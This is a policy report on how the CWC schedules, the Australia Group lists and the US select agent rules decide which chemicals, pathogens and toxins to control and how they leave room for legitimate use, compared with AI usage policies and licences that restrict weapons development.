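# How Chemical and Biological Control Lists Are Made and Revised, and What AI Use Restrictions Can Learn

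## What are control lists and AI use restrictions?

A control list is an official list of items whose possession, production or export carries legal duties, such as obtaining a licence, registering with an authority or admitting inspectors. Governments keep these lists for chemicals, pathogens (organisms that cause disease), toxins (poisons that living organisms produce), and laboratory and factory equipment that has peaceful uses but could also serve a weapons programme. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write use restrictions, which are terms in a licence or policy that list forbidden uses of a model, such as developing weapons.

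Control lists and AI use restrictions both deal with dual-use items, which have legitimate uses and also uses that cause serious harm. A simple ban would stop the legitimate uses too.

Phosgene is a chemical example. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty against chemical weapons, classes it as a choking agent. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes how such agents make the air sacs of the lungs secrete fluid until the victim in effect drowns. Armies used phosgene in the First World War. Manufacturers now use it to make foams, coatings, plastics and pharmaceuticals, according to OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats.

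*Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, poses the same problem. Anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States in 2001, but laboratories still need to work with such dangerous organisms. According to *About Us* by the Federal Select Agent Program, the US government programme that regulates them, this research has improved the detection, prevention, diagnosis and treatment of some of the most threatening diseases.

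### Four bodies of rules

Two treaties, one export control arrangement and one set of US regulations show the main ways in which governments deal with such items.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists toxic chemicals and their precursors (chemicals used to make them) in three schedules. Scheduled chemicals are subject to declaration and inspection, under rules that vary in strictness by schedule. Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities. Phosgene is the first entry in Schedule 3. According to *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, a plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare its production,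 and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is also subject to inspection.

The entry for phosgene names one substance. Other entries, called family entries, apply to every member of a defined class of related chemicals, so the list can cover substances it does not name individually.

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that agrees on common export control lists for chemical and biological items. Its five lists cover chemical weapons precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Each participating government, rather than the group itself, applies the lists through its own law and requires exporters to get its permission before sending a listed item abroad. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government refuses permission when it judges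 that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Participants also agree to consult a government that has refused a sale before they approve an essentially identical one.

The US select agent list is a domestic list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, whose holders must register with the government and meet security rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, which covers threats to animals and plants, jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme regulates 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered entities, including university, government and commercial laboratories, and carried out 196 inspections. Anyone who works with a select agent must first pass an FBI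 security risk assessment. The programme goes back to 1995, when a microbiologist obtained three vials of plague bacteria by misrepresenting the reason for the purchase. Congress ordered the first list the following year and strengthened the system after the anthrax attacks.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no list. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). Its first article bans biological agents and toxins whose type or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people. The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. No body like the OPCW inspects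 for compliance. A small Implementation Support Unit handles administration, the member states review the treaty every five years, and a state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council. Each member must enforce the ban at home, and the treaty relies heavily in practice on national measures such as export controls and criminal penalties.

### What a listing does

A listing usually regulates an item without banning it. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is on all three sets of lists. It is a Schedule 1 chemical under the CWC, which requires declaration and inspection. It also appears in the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), so exporting it requires a licence. Ricin is a US select agent as well, and a laboratory must register if one investigator there controls more than 1,000 milligrams. None of these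 listings makes every possession of ricin a crime. The CWC even allows a small-scale facility to produce Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

The general purpose criterion bans outright any toxic chemical or biological agent intended for hostile purposes, whether or not it is on a list. The Annex on Chemicals therefore states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons"; they identify the chemicals that governments declare and inspectors check. Export law also covers unlisted goods, through catch-all controls. These require an exporter to seek a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects, or the authorities have warned, that it is meant for a weapons programme.

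Items can also be removed from a list, which is called delisting. In March 2026, for example, the Australia Group removed one virus from its pathogen list but kept the numbered line, with a note of the removal.

### Usage policies and behavioural-use licences

AI developers restrict use through two instruments, and which one applies depends largely on where the model runs.

With a hosted service, the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The rules for these customers form a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy. The developer includes the policy in its terms of service, so a customer who accepts the terms and then breaks the policy is in breach of contract. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, an April 2024 survey of 30 developers, describes the usual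 penalties as limits on the number of requests or a ban on the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* likewise lists loss of access among the responses to users who try to plan violence with the company's tools. A developer that hosts a model can also screen requests or outputs with a classifier, a program that sorts them into categories and can block the forbidden ones.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer may attach a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use, copy and adapt the model provided they avoid the uses it lists. The legal footing is different because the licence is a permission from whoever holds the copyright or other rights in the material, and anyone who breaks its conditions can no longer rely on that permission. Of Klyman's 30 developers, 12 openly released the weights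 of their main models but still tried to restrict their use. Such releases often carry the label "open-source", although open-source software by definition has no use restrictions.

The two instruments differ more in enforcement than in legal form. Klyman compares enforcement on a hosted service to moderating a social media platform, but strict enforcement is "near impossible" once a model runs on the user's own machine. As of April 2024, no one had tested the legality of enforcement under Responsible AI Licenses, the best-known family of behavioural-use licences, and few people were paid to enforce them. Klyman still expects the licences to have some deterrent effect, since most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow clear terms even if nobody enforces them. That is plausible for a firm with lawyers and a reputation, but unenforced terms offer little protection against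 the people a weapons clause is meant to stop.

Private companies choose their own AI use restrictions. Governments had shown interest in these restrictions by 2024, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies. But Klyman found nothing in the Act that requires providers to enforce those policies or forbid any particular use. A laboratory that breaks the select agent rules can face civil penalties or prosecution, while a customer who breaks a usage policy mainly faces a dispute with the supplier, unless the conduct is also a crime.

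### Listing things and listing uses

Chemical and biological control lists mostly name physical items, while AI restrictions name uses. A chemist can test whether a drum contains phosgene, and a laboratory can measure how much toxin it has in the freezer. The duty to declare or register follows from those facts, without anyone having to judge the holder's intentions. An AI developer supplies much the same model to a pharmacology student, a hospital and a would-be poisoner, and the restriction applies to what each of them does with it. The developer therefore has to infer each customer's purpose from the request and whatever else it knows about them.

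Two real entries show the difference. The first covers botulinum neurotoxins, the nerve poisons that cause botulism and that doctors use, in approved products, as medicine. Its terms come from eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, the section of the online US federal regulations that lists agents dangerous to human health. The second is a weapons clause from the usage policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The clause's April 2026 wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record of the company's terms, and the exception shown comes from Anthropic's own *Usage Policy*.

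| Part of the entry | A thing: botulinum neurotoxins | A use: developing weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "Botulinum neurotoxins", marked as Tier 1, the group with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse | Synthesising or otherwise developing high-yield explosives or "biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons or their precursors" |
| Threshold | More than 1 milligram in total under the control of one principal investigator, treating physician or veterinarian, or commercial manufacturer or distributor | No quantity |
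| Exception | Among others: toxin still in its natural environment, non-toxic forms, and toxin identified in an original food or clinical sample | Anthropic may tailor restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate |
| Consequence | Registration, FBI assessment of staff, inspection and extra Tier 1 requirements | Anthropic may slow, suspend or end the customer's access |

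The select agent entry covers a substance, whose boundaries are defined by biochemistry. Even substances can be hard to specify, and OPCW's scientific advisers have warned against relying only on registry numbers, the unique codes that identify chemicals in databases, to decide what a schedule covers. The AI clause instead covers an activity. It refers to weapons and precursors as classes and does not specify how close a question about chemistry must come to "developing" one before the clause applies.

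The regulation and the weapons clause differ most on thresholds. A laboratory can check for itself whether it holds more than one milligram of a toxin, and the regulation sets a limit for every toxin it lists, up to 10,000 milligrams for the least tightly controlled. Anyone who transfers an amount below the limit must still identify the recipient and document a legitimate need for the toxin. The weapons clause has no comparable measure, since it describes the explosives it covers as "high-yield" but gives no number.

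Any laboratory can read the select agent exclusions and work out whether it qualifies, while the Anthropic exception depends on the company's judgement and on a contract with a particular customer. Most of the select agent duties apply before anything has gone wrong, since a laboratory must register to hold the toxin at all, whereas the AI penalties apply after a breach.

Anthropic has since revised its policy, so the clause in the table illustrates the form of such an entry but may not match the current text. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records a version effective from 12 November 2026, with new provisions on weapons development and a warning among the possible responses. The weapons entry in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which OpenAI replaced in November 2026, likewise prohibited an activity, "weapons development, procurement, or use", without specifying a quantity.

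The division between things and uses is not strict. The Australia Group's pathogen list covers certain genetic material from listed bacteria and fungi only if it poses a significant hazard or could make an organism more able to cause disease, which is a test of what the material can do. The general purpose criterion is also a rule about use, so an AI weapons clause resembles the core prohibitions of the CWC and the BWC more closely than it resembles the schedules. However, the CWC supplements its ban on hostile purposes with lists of specific chemicals that inspectors can look for, and the weapons clauses quoted here have no such list.

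## By what tests is a chemical or pathogen listed?

Officials put a chemical, pathogen or toxin on a control list after judging it against published criteria. The CWC, the Australia Group and the US select agent programme each have their own. All three sets of criteria consider the harm an item could do, but they give different weight to peaceful uses and past weapons programmes. Only the Australia Group's criteria include whether a control would work.

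### The CWC guidelines

The OPCW's Annex on Chemicals begins with guidelines for each schedule. Governments must take these into account when they consider where a toxic chemical or precursor belongs. Each schedule lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B.

| Test | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past as a weapon | Development, production, stockpiling or use as a chemical weapon | Not a criterion | Production, stockpiling or use as a chemical weapon |
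| Toxicity | Lethal or incapacitating, with other properties that would enable use as a weapon | The same, with properties that could enable such use | The same, with properties that might enable such use |
| Structural likeness | Close relation to a toxic chemical already in Schedule 1, with comparable properties, known or expected | Not a criterion | Not a criterion |
| Role as a precursor | Possible use in the final single stage of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Possible use in a final-stage reaction that forms a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2A, or importance in producing one | Importance in producing chemicals in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2B |
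| Peaceful use | Little or no use for permitted purposes | No production in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes | Possible production in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes |

The wording loosens from one schedule to the next. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that pose a "high risk" to the convention's purpose, Schedule 2 for those that pose a "significant risk" and Schedule 3 for those that pose "a risk". Schedule 1 covers chemicals whose properties "would" enable their use as weapons, which becomes "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3. The guidelines set no lethal dose for these terms and no tonnage for "large commercial quantities". They also leave open how many criteria a chemical must meet, so governments have to weigh one against another.

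Structural similarity is a criterion only for Schedule 1. Governments can use it to list a chemical that closely resembles a listed one and probably behaves like it. They don't have to show that anyone has made a weapon from the chemical, so a listing can rest on a prediction. For precursors, the most important criterion is how late in the weapon's production they are used. Schedule 1 covers those that a weapon maker could use in the last stage, even if that stage happens inside the munition.

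A chemical's schedule depends heavily on its peaceful uses. Phosgene is lethal, and its use in war meets the first Schedule 1 criterion. Mustard gas, which has a similar history, is in Schedule 1, but phosgene is in Schedule 3 because it has too many industrial uses to meet the "little or no use" test. If schedules were based on danger alone, ordinary plastics plants would fall under rules meant for substances that almost nobody needs. The peaceful-use criterion accounts for the burden that controls would place on legitimate users, so a very dangerous chemical can end up in the least strict schedule.

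### The Australia Group's four factors

Participants in the Australia Group use four "Factors for Consideration" when they discuss adding, changing or removing an item:

1. whether any actor has used, developed, produced, transferred, sought or acquired the item for chemical or biological weapons purposes;
2. whether the item has significant potential for any of these;
3. whether control would hinder the spread, development, production or use of such weapons, or participants could reasonably expect it to;
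4. whether control would be reasonably practical to implement and enforce, in economic and administrative terms.

The same four factors apply to a virus, a precursor and a fermenter, which is why none of them mentions toxicity or fatality rates. The first factor is broader than the CWC's test of past use, because an attempt to buy an item counts and "any actor" includes terrorist groups as well as states.

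The third and fourth factors have no counterpart in the CWC guidelines, because they concern whether a control would work. Requiring an export licence for a dangerous pathogen with a long weapons history would achieve little if anyone could collect the organism from local livestock. These factors give participants a reason to leave such an item off the list, or to narrow the entry to something customs officers can enforce.

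Peaceful use affects what is practical "in economic and administrative terms", but it is not a separate factor. It is more prominent in the U.S. Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), a guide for export control officials. According to the handbook, the Australia Group wants licensing measures that impede weapons production, are reasonably easy to implement and do not impede normal trade for legitimate purposes.

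The group describes the factors as "not prescriptive, restrictive or exhaustive". Participants may therefore raise other considerations, and an item that satisfies all four factors need not be listed. The group makes all its decisions by consensus among 42 countries and the European Commission, so a single objection can block a listing.

### Select agents and Tier 1

A 2002 US law, now in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires the health secretary to list each biological agent and toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary must consider the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The law also allows any other criteria the secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other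 vulnerable groups. The Department of Agriculture keeps a parallel list for threats to animals and plants, and some agents are on both lists.

CDC reviews the list for the secretary and has divided the four statutory headings into 15 narrower criteria, which appear in the December 2024 final rule, the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). The health criteria include the fatality rate, long-term effects and whether people already have immunity. Contagiousness covers the rate of transmission and how stable an agent is in the air. Ease of production, ease of genetic alteration and the difficulty of cleaning up after a release come under "other criteria". Ease of production matters more to an attacker than to a doctor, so part of the assessment of weapons potential depends on the law's most open-ended heading.

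None of the 15 criteria covers peaceful use or past use as a weapon. The law requires the regulations to keep agents available for research, education and other legitimate purposes, but that duty affects the rules for laboratories, not the choice of agents.

CDC also considers how closely a pathogen is related to those already listed, much as the CWC guidelines consider chemical structure. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added Lujo and Chapare, two newly described viruses that cause haemorrhagic fever. CDC acknowledged that the scientific literature on both was small, but Lujo had a fatality rate of 80%, and both viruses were related to others on the list. Some commenters objected that no valid evidence showed the viruses would make effective terrorist weapons, while another wanted CDC to list every virus in the same family, the arenaviruses,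 that causes haemorrhagic fever. CDC rejected both arguments. It decides on each virus separately because members of the family differ in how deadly and transmissible they are.

Tier 1, the group of select agents with the strictest security rules, has a different test. In July 2010 the White House ordered the health and agriculture departments to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. These agents must also have the most significant potential for mass casualties, or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence.

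A panel of federal experts recommended 11 agents for Tier 1, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Panel Selects Tier 1 Agents* (2011). *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) reports that the two departments judged each candidate against 20 criteria and named 13 agents in 2012. These included the organisms that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. The departments have since added two agents and removed none.

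### One chemical and one pathogen under each set of tests

Phosgene belongs in Schedule 3 of the CWC for the reasons above, and it cannot be a select agent under the US law, however dangerous it is, because it is neither an organism nor a toxin. The Australia Group's factors give a less clear answer. Phosgene easily meets the first two, on past use and potential use. The other two make control harder to justify for a chemical that industry makes in bulk, because buyers have more possible sources and officials have more legitimate orders to process. The group's chemical list is also a list of precursors, whereas the CWC annex lists phosgene as a toxic chemical.

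*Brucella suis* is a bacterium that infects animals and can cause brucellosis, usually a mild, flu-like illness, in people. In the 1950s, the United States made it one of its first biological weapons. That history fully meets the Australia Group's first factor, and the U.S. Government handbook shows the bacterium on the group's list with two related species. It is not on the CWC schedules, which contain no living organisms, but the BWC bans its use as a weapon.

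CDC applied the US criteria to the same three species and reached the opposite result. In the proposed rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the agency took the statutory headings in turn:

- **Health effects:** *Brucella* infections usually kill only 1–2% of untreated patients.
- **Contagiousness:** people catch the disease from animals or animal products, and there is no sign that they pass it on through casual contact.
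- **Treatment:** antibiotics work.

Some commenters wanted to keep the bacteria on the list because a small dose can cause infection and because clinical laboratories report *Brucella* infections among their staff more often than any other infection. CDC agreed about the dose but gave more weight to the low fatality rate and the lack of spread between people. In its proposal, it mentioned the bacteria's history as weapons but noted that scientists have since identified many pathogens that are more potent. Livestock groups also argued that the listing hampered work on animal vaccines and tests. All three species left the US list on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 SA Grams* (2025).

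Both regimes could be right about *Brucella*, because an export licence affects only shipments abroad, while a select agent listing burdens every domestic laboratory that wants to study the organism. A government can therefore reasonably demand stronger evidence of danger before listing a select agent. But the Australia Group's first factor, unlike the US criteria, also gives weight to a weapons programme that ended decades ago.

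Other items show the same pattern. The table draws on the handbook, the US rules and OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated version of the schedules. The entry for yellow fever also relies on the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a study by a scientific committee that advised the US government.

| Item | CWC schedules | Australia Group list (2024 handbook) | US select agent list |
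|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin and saxitoxin | Schedule 1 | Present | Present, but not in Tier 1 |
| Botulinum neurotoxins | Absent | Present | Tier 1 |
| Nipah virus | Outside their scope | Present | Tier 1 |
| Four hantaviruses (Andes, Dobrava, Hantaan and Sin Nombre) | Outside their scope | Present | Absent; CDC decided in 2024 not to add them |
| Yellow fever virus | Outside their scope | Present | Absent; health officials removed it because a safe, effective vaccine exists |

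The CWC and US lists differ most on toxins. The CWC puts ricin and saxitoxin in Schedule 1, its strictest schedule, but does not schedule botulinum neurotoxins. The top US tier includes botulinum neurotoxins but not ricin or saxitoxin. Botulinum toxin's medical use would count against a Schedule 1 listing under the "little or no use" test, but the US criteria do not consider medical use. The CWC's general purpose criterion still bans botulinum weapons.

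For the hantaviruses, CDC relied on evidence that they rarely spread between people and are hard to grow in a laboratory. A virus that is hard to grow should also have less "significant potential" under the Australia Group's second factor, yet the group lists all four, and the reason is not clear from its published factors.

### Who applies the tests, and what they publish

Governments decide what the CWC schedules contain, and OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advises on the chemistry. According to OPCW's annotated annex, the board has recommended that a salt of a scheduled chemical be treated as the chemical itself. Such advice settles which chemicals an entry covers. Chemists can also estimate toxicity, but whether a chemical has "little" peaceful use or poses a "significant" risk is a judgement that diplomats negotiate.

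Experts from the Australia Group's participating governments regularly review the lists before the participants decide on changes. The group publishes the lists and the four factors. The factors are unweighted, and the group's statement of them includes no worked example.

The US process is the most open of the three. CDC takes advice from a committee of federal employees from health, agriculture, homeland security and defence agencies. The committee met seven times in 2020 to review 335 public comments on possible changes. CDC then publishes a proposal, invites further comments and answers them in print.

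CDC moved Nipah virus to Tier 1 even though nine of the ten people or groups who commented on the move opposed it. Eight of them thought the case was no stronger than for other equally hazardous pathogens. According to the Federal Register, CDC cited the virus's spread between people, a fatality rate of 40–100%, a low infectious dose and lasting neurological damage. Every laboratory registered for Nipah already worked with other Tier 1 agents, so the change would cost them little.

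CDC's decision on the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin was less consistent with its own test. The agency had proposed removing the bacteria from Tier 1 while keeping the toxin there, and nine of 14 commenters agreed. In the final rule, CDC stated that the bacteria do not meet the Tier 1 standard, but it kept them in Tier 1 because laboratories and inspectors would struggle to apply separate rules to the bacteria and the toxin. That reason is sensible and closely resembles the Australia Group's fourth factor, but it is not part of the Tier 1 test.

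The US government keeps some of its reasoning from the public. The Department of Homeland Security's assessment of biological threats was classified when the National Research Council examined the system in 2010. Wells and colleagues, biosecurity researchers at Georgetown University, complain that the government has revealed little of its deliberations and published no criteria for removing an agent from the list or from Tier 1, but they welcome the clearer criteria in the 2024 review.

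### Judgement and politics behind the criteria

The National Research Council committee studied whether a computer could identify select agents from their genetic sequences and concluded that this was not feasible, because science could not yet predict from an organism's genes how dangerous it is, and because select agent status depends partly on matters outside biology. The committee called that status "a judgment call and a policy decision".

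Smallpox and polio illustrate the second reason. Both viruses can kill, but only smallpox is a select agent. Routine smallpox vaccination has ended, so many people have no immunity, and both the United States and the Soviet Union tried to turn the virus into a weapon. Polio still circulates in some countries, which makes it hard to restrict, and vaccination limits the harm it could do. The committee noted that if polio vaccination stopped, officials might see polio as a potential weapon too.

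Under international trade rules, a single case of foot-and-mouth disease can halt a country's exports of animal products. The committee concluded that agents like the foot-and-mouth virus are on the US list because of their economic consequences, not because they threaten human health. This is a political choice, but an openly made one, since the Agriculture Department's list exists to protect animals and their products.

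According to the committee, officials also considered public perception and past state weapons programmes, but it found no example of either in the health department's published reasons. The committee added that officials treated agents from old weapons programmes as the greatest risks even when later science suggested otherwise.

Officials also consider the burden on research, though the law does not name it. In early 2004, they left the SARS coronavirus off the list partly because restrictions could have slowed the scientific response to the disease. When CDC proposed adding the virus in 2009, all ten commenters objected, mostly for similar reasons. CDC added it in 2012, after a later round of comments brought some support. The agency cited the lack of vaccines and proven treatments, and said few people were likely to be immune to a virus that no longer circulated.

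Wells and colleagues tested the suspicion about old weapons programmes by comparing the 15 agents in Tier 1 with the 48 other select agents. They found public evidence of past weapons work, including unsuccessful attempts, for 80% of the Tier 1 agents and 52% of the rest. The odds of such a history were 3.68 times as high in Tier 1, above the threshold of 3 they had chosen for a distinguishing feature.

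This is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages represent only 12 of 15 agents and 25 of 48, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 15, so chance could explain the difference. Weapons programmes also had reason to choose deadly agents. Tier 1 agents kill 48% of untreated victims on average, compared with 24% for the others, so officials who looked only at deadliness would still have picked many former weapons.

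Wells and colleagues also found that 73% of Tier 1 agents have a treatment, compared with 12.5% of the rest, even though an available treatment should make an agent less threatening. Vaccines are also more common in Tier 1, and they suggest this is because governments spend more on countermeasures for the agents they fear most. If the same is true of treatments, they may be a result of an agent's reputation. Having a treatment has not been enough to get any agent out of Tier 1, and no published test sets how effective a treatment would have to be.

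## How do the lists leave room for legitimate use?

Once an item is on a control list, the rules attached to its entry determine how much ordinary work can continue. Officials can set a minimum quantity below which the rules don't apply, apply lighter rules to the chemicals that industry needs most, exempt weak strains of a pathogen, or judge exports case by case. All of these measures reduce the burden on honest users, but they also leave some dangerous material that officials don't see.

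### Duties that grow with quantity

Under the CWC's Verification Annex, which OPCW publishes, each state may hold up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Protective work includes testing masks and detectors. The rules for making these chemicals depend on the amount and the purpose:

- A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes owes OPCW no declaration and no inspection.
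- A facility that makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for the same purposes needs its government's approval, and its work is open to declaration and inspection.
- The 100-gram exemption does not extend to protective work. A state may approve one facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for that purpose.
- All other production has to take place at a single small-scale facility, whose reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each.

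Both governments must also give 30 days' notice before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. For saxitoxin, the toxin that causes paralytic shellfish poisoning, they can give notice as late as the time of the transfer if the shipment is 5 milligrams or less and is for medical or diagnostic use.

Plant sites that handle Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals have one threshold for declaration and a higher one for routine inspection. The inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, according to NACWC's *Thresholds*, although the ratio is lower for Schedule 3.

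| Chemicals | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Mixtures exempt from declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2A | 1 kg | 10 kg | 1% or less; up to 10% if the annual amount is below the inspection threshold |
| Other Schedule 2A toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Same as for BZ |
| Schedule 2B precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 30% or less |
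| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 30% or less |

A Schedule 2 site counts what it produces, processes or consumes, while a Schedule 3 site counts only what it produces. A factory that uses phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, but makes none does not have to file a plant-site declaration for it. Under UK government guidance (2025), sites must also declare in advance any Schedule 3 production above the threshold planned for the coming year, and a site that expects no declarable activity must state this categorically.

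Inspections are lighter for Schedule 3 too. Under the OPCW annex, inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice, normally finish within 24 hours and visit a site no more than twice a year. The annex also caps each country's routine inspections at three a year plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. The cap covers Schedule 3 sites and plants that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals combined, so a country with 100 such sites faces at most eight inspections a year.

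### Mixtures

A threshold for a chemical needs a rule for counting that chemical in mixtures. The Verification Annex generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical, unless its ease of recovery and total weight pose a risk. It left member states to agree on specific figures.

They settled the easier cases first. The OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) set the 30% limit for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals. Agreement on the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2A took until December 2009, when the OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009) set the stricter limits in the table and asked states to apply them "as soon as practicable".

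The United States took more than 13 years to act on the OPCW guidelines. Until July 2023, its regulations required companies to count Schedule 2A mixtures only if they contained 30% or more of the chemical. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then lowered the threshold to 10%. The bureau explained in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) that it went no lower because a 1998 law, which predates the OPCW guidelines, forbids routine reporting or inspection for mixtures with less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical. US declarations therefore still fall short of the guidelines for some weak mixtures that a plant handles in large amounts.

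The delay probably did little harm. Schedule 2A contains only three chemicals, and the bureau describes their commercial uses as extremely limited. But Congress's exemption stayed in law after the technical advice on where to set the limit had changed. Other countries were slow too. In July 2025, OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) was still asking governments whether they had applied the 2009 limits.

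### Exclusion amounts and exempt strains

Each toxin limit in the US select agent rules, such as the one milligram for botulinum neurotoxins, is officially called an "exclusion amount." In January 2025 CDC raised the amount from 100 to 200 milligrams for the short, paralytic alpha conotoxins, a group of toxins from cone snail venom.

CDC based the change on Department of Homeland Security models that simulated attacks in which people inhale or swallow a toxin, and estimated how different concentrations would affect public health. After reviewing the models, CDC found that the lethal doses of conotoxins are comparable to those of other toxins with much higher exclusion amounts, and concluded that the old limit could hold back research without making anyone safer. All eight commenters agreed. Only four registered entities worked with these toxins, so the change probably mainly helps laboratories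 outside the programme that want to use more than 100 milligrams. CDC's explanation did not give the modelled casualties. Its comparison with toxins that have "much higher" limits might seem to justify more than a doubling, and an outsider cannot tell why it chose 200 milligrams.

For living organisms, the rules exempt strains that do not pose a severe threat, such as low-pathogenic avian influenza and, since 2012, the milder of the two main variants of monkeypox virus, now called clade II. A weight limit would make little sense, because a laboratory can grow more of an organism.

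A laboratory has to show that its sample belongs to the exempt strain. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, the available diagnostic tests did not distinguish between the two clades of monkeypox virus, and the select agent programme told laboratories to treat any virus of unknown clade as a select agent. Diagnostic laboratories have a separate exemption, provided they secure, report and destroy positive samples. One commenter told CDC in 2024 that listing the more severe clade could still hinder early detection through wastewater and burden poorly funded clinics. CDC pointed to the diagnostic exemption and kept the listing, but its reply did not address wastewater.

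### Export licences

Export controls leave room for legitimate trade because licensing officers judge applications individually. An officer can approve a pathogen for a vaccine maker and refuse it to an unknown trading company. Governments can also waive the licence requirement for trusted destinations. In December 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed US chemical and biological weapons controls on specified pathogens and toxins going to Australia Group members.

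There is little documentation of how often governments refuse licences for listed chemical and biological items. The Australia Group does not publish total applications or refusals, which would be needed to calculate a refusal rate. Such a rate would also be hard to interpret, since a low one could mean either that almost all buyers are legitimate or that exporters drop doubtful orders before they apply.

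### The *Brucella* delisting

Exclusion amounts and exempt strains did not solve the problem for scientists who study brucellosis in livestock. A realistic vaccine trial puts vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones to see whether the disease spreads. The select agent rules had "effectively prohibited" such trials, according to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024). The rules had also limited large-animal studies and outbreak monitoring.

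Few couriers would carry select agents, so laboratories also paid a few thousand dollars in shipping alone to send a sample to another state. As a result, reference and research laboratories shared fewer samples. After delisting, a laboratory needs a $150 permit to make the same shipment.

Most of the people who commented wanted the bacteria off the list. In 2020, 325 of the 335 comments to CDC favoured removing at least one of the three species, and two favoured keeping them. In 2024, CDC received 37 comments for removal and none against. In its own consultation, APHIS counted 44 comments for removing all three species, 11 for removing only *B. abortus*, and two against. The comments show what livestock groups, state veterinarians and researchers wanted, but not whether the risk was acceptable. People who would gain from the change had a much stronger reason to write in than members of the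 public, who would share a small risk.

CDC had already argued that the bacteria pose little threat to people. APHIS argued that an attacker would struggle to cause a large outbreak in cattle, because infection takes a high concentration of *B. abortus* and modern farming limits contact between herds. It added that a vaccine and quarantine procedures already exist. A small dose can infect a person, which doesn't contradict APHIS's point about cattle but makes the bacteria a greater hazard to laboratory staff than that point alone would suggest.

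One opponent wanted to wait for a better vaccine and described an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary workers were exposed to *B. abortus* while vaccinating cattle, with several deaths. APHIS replied that in the United States antibiotics are widely available and deaths are rare. The other opponent believed that *B. abortus* was a pretext for killing bison rather than a real disease. APHIS replied that the disease is documented in both cattle and bison.

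Other commenters asked which controls would remain after delisting. The APHIS rule states that farms still have to report brucellosis outbreaks and that the national eradication programme continues, since both fall under a different law. Federal guidance still recommends biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of laboratory containment, for work with the bacteria. That guidance can protect workers from accidents, but delisting ends the select agent programme's checks, including the FBI assessment for people who work only with *Brucella*.

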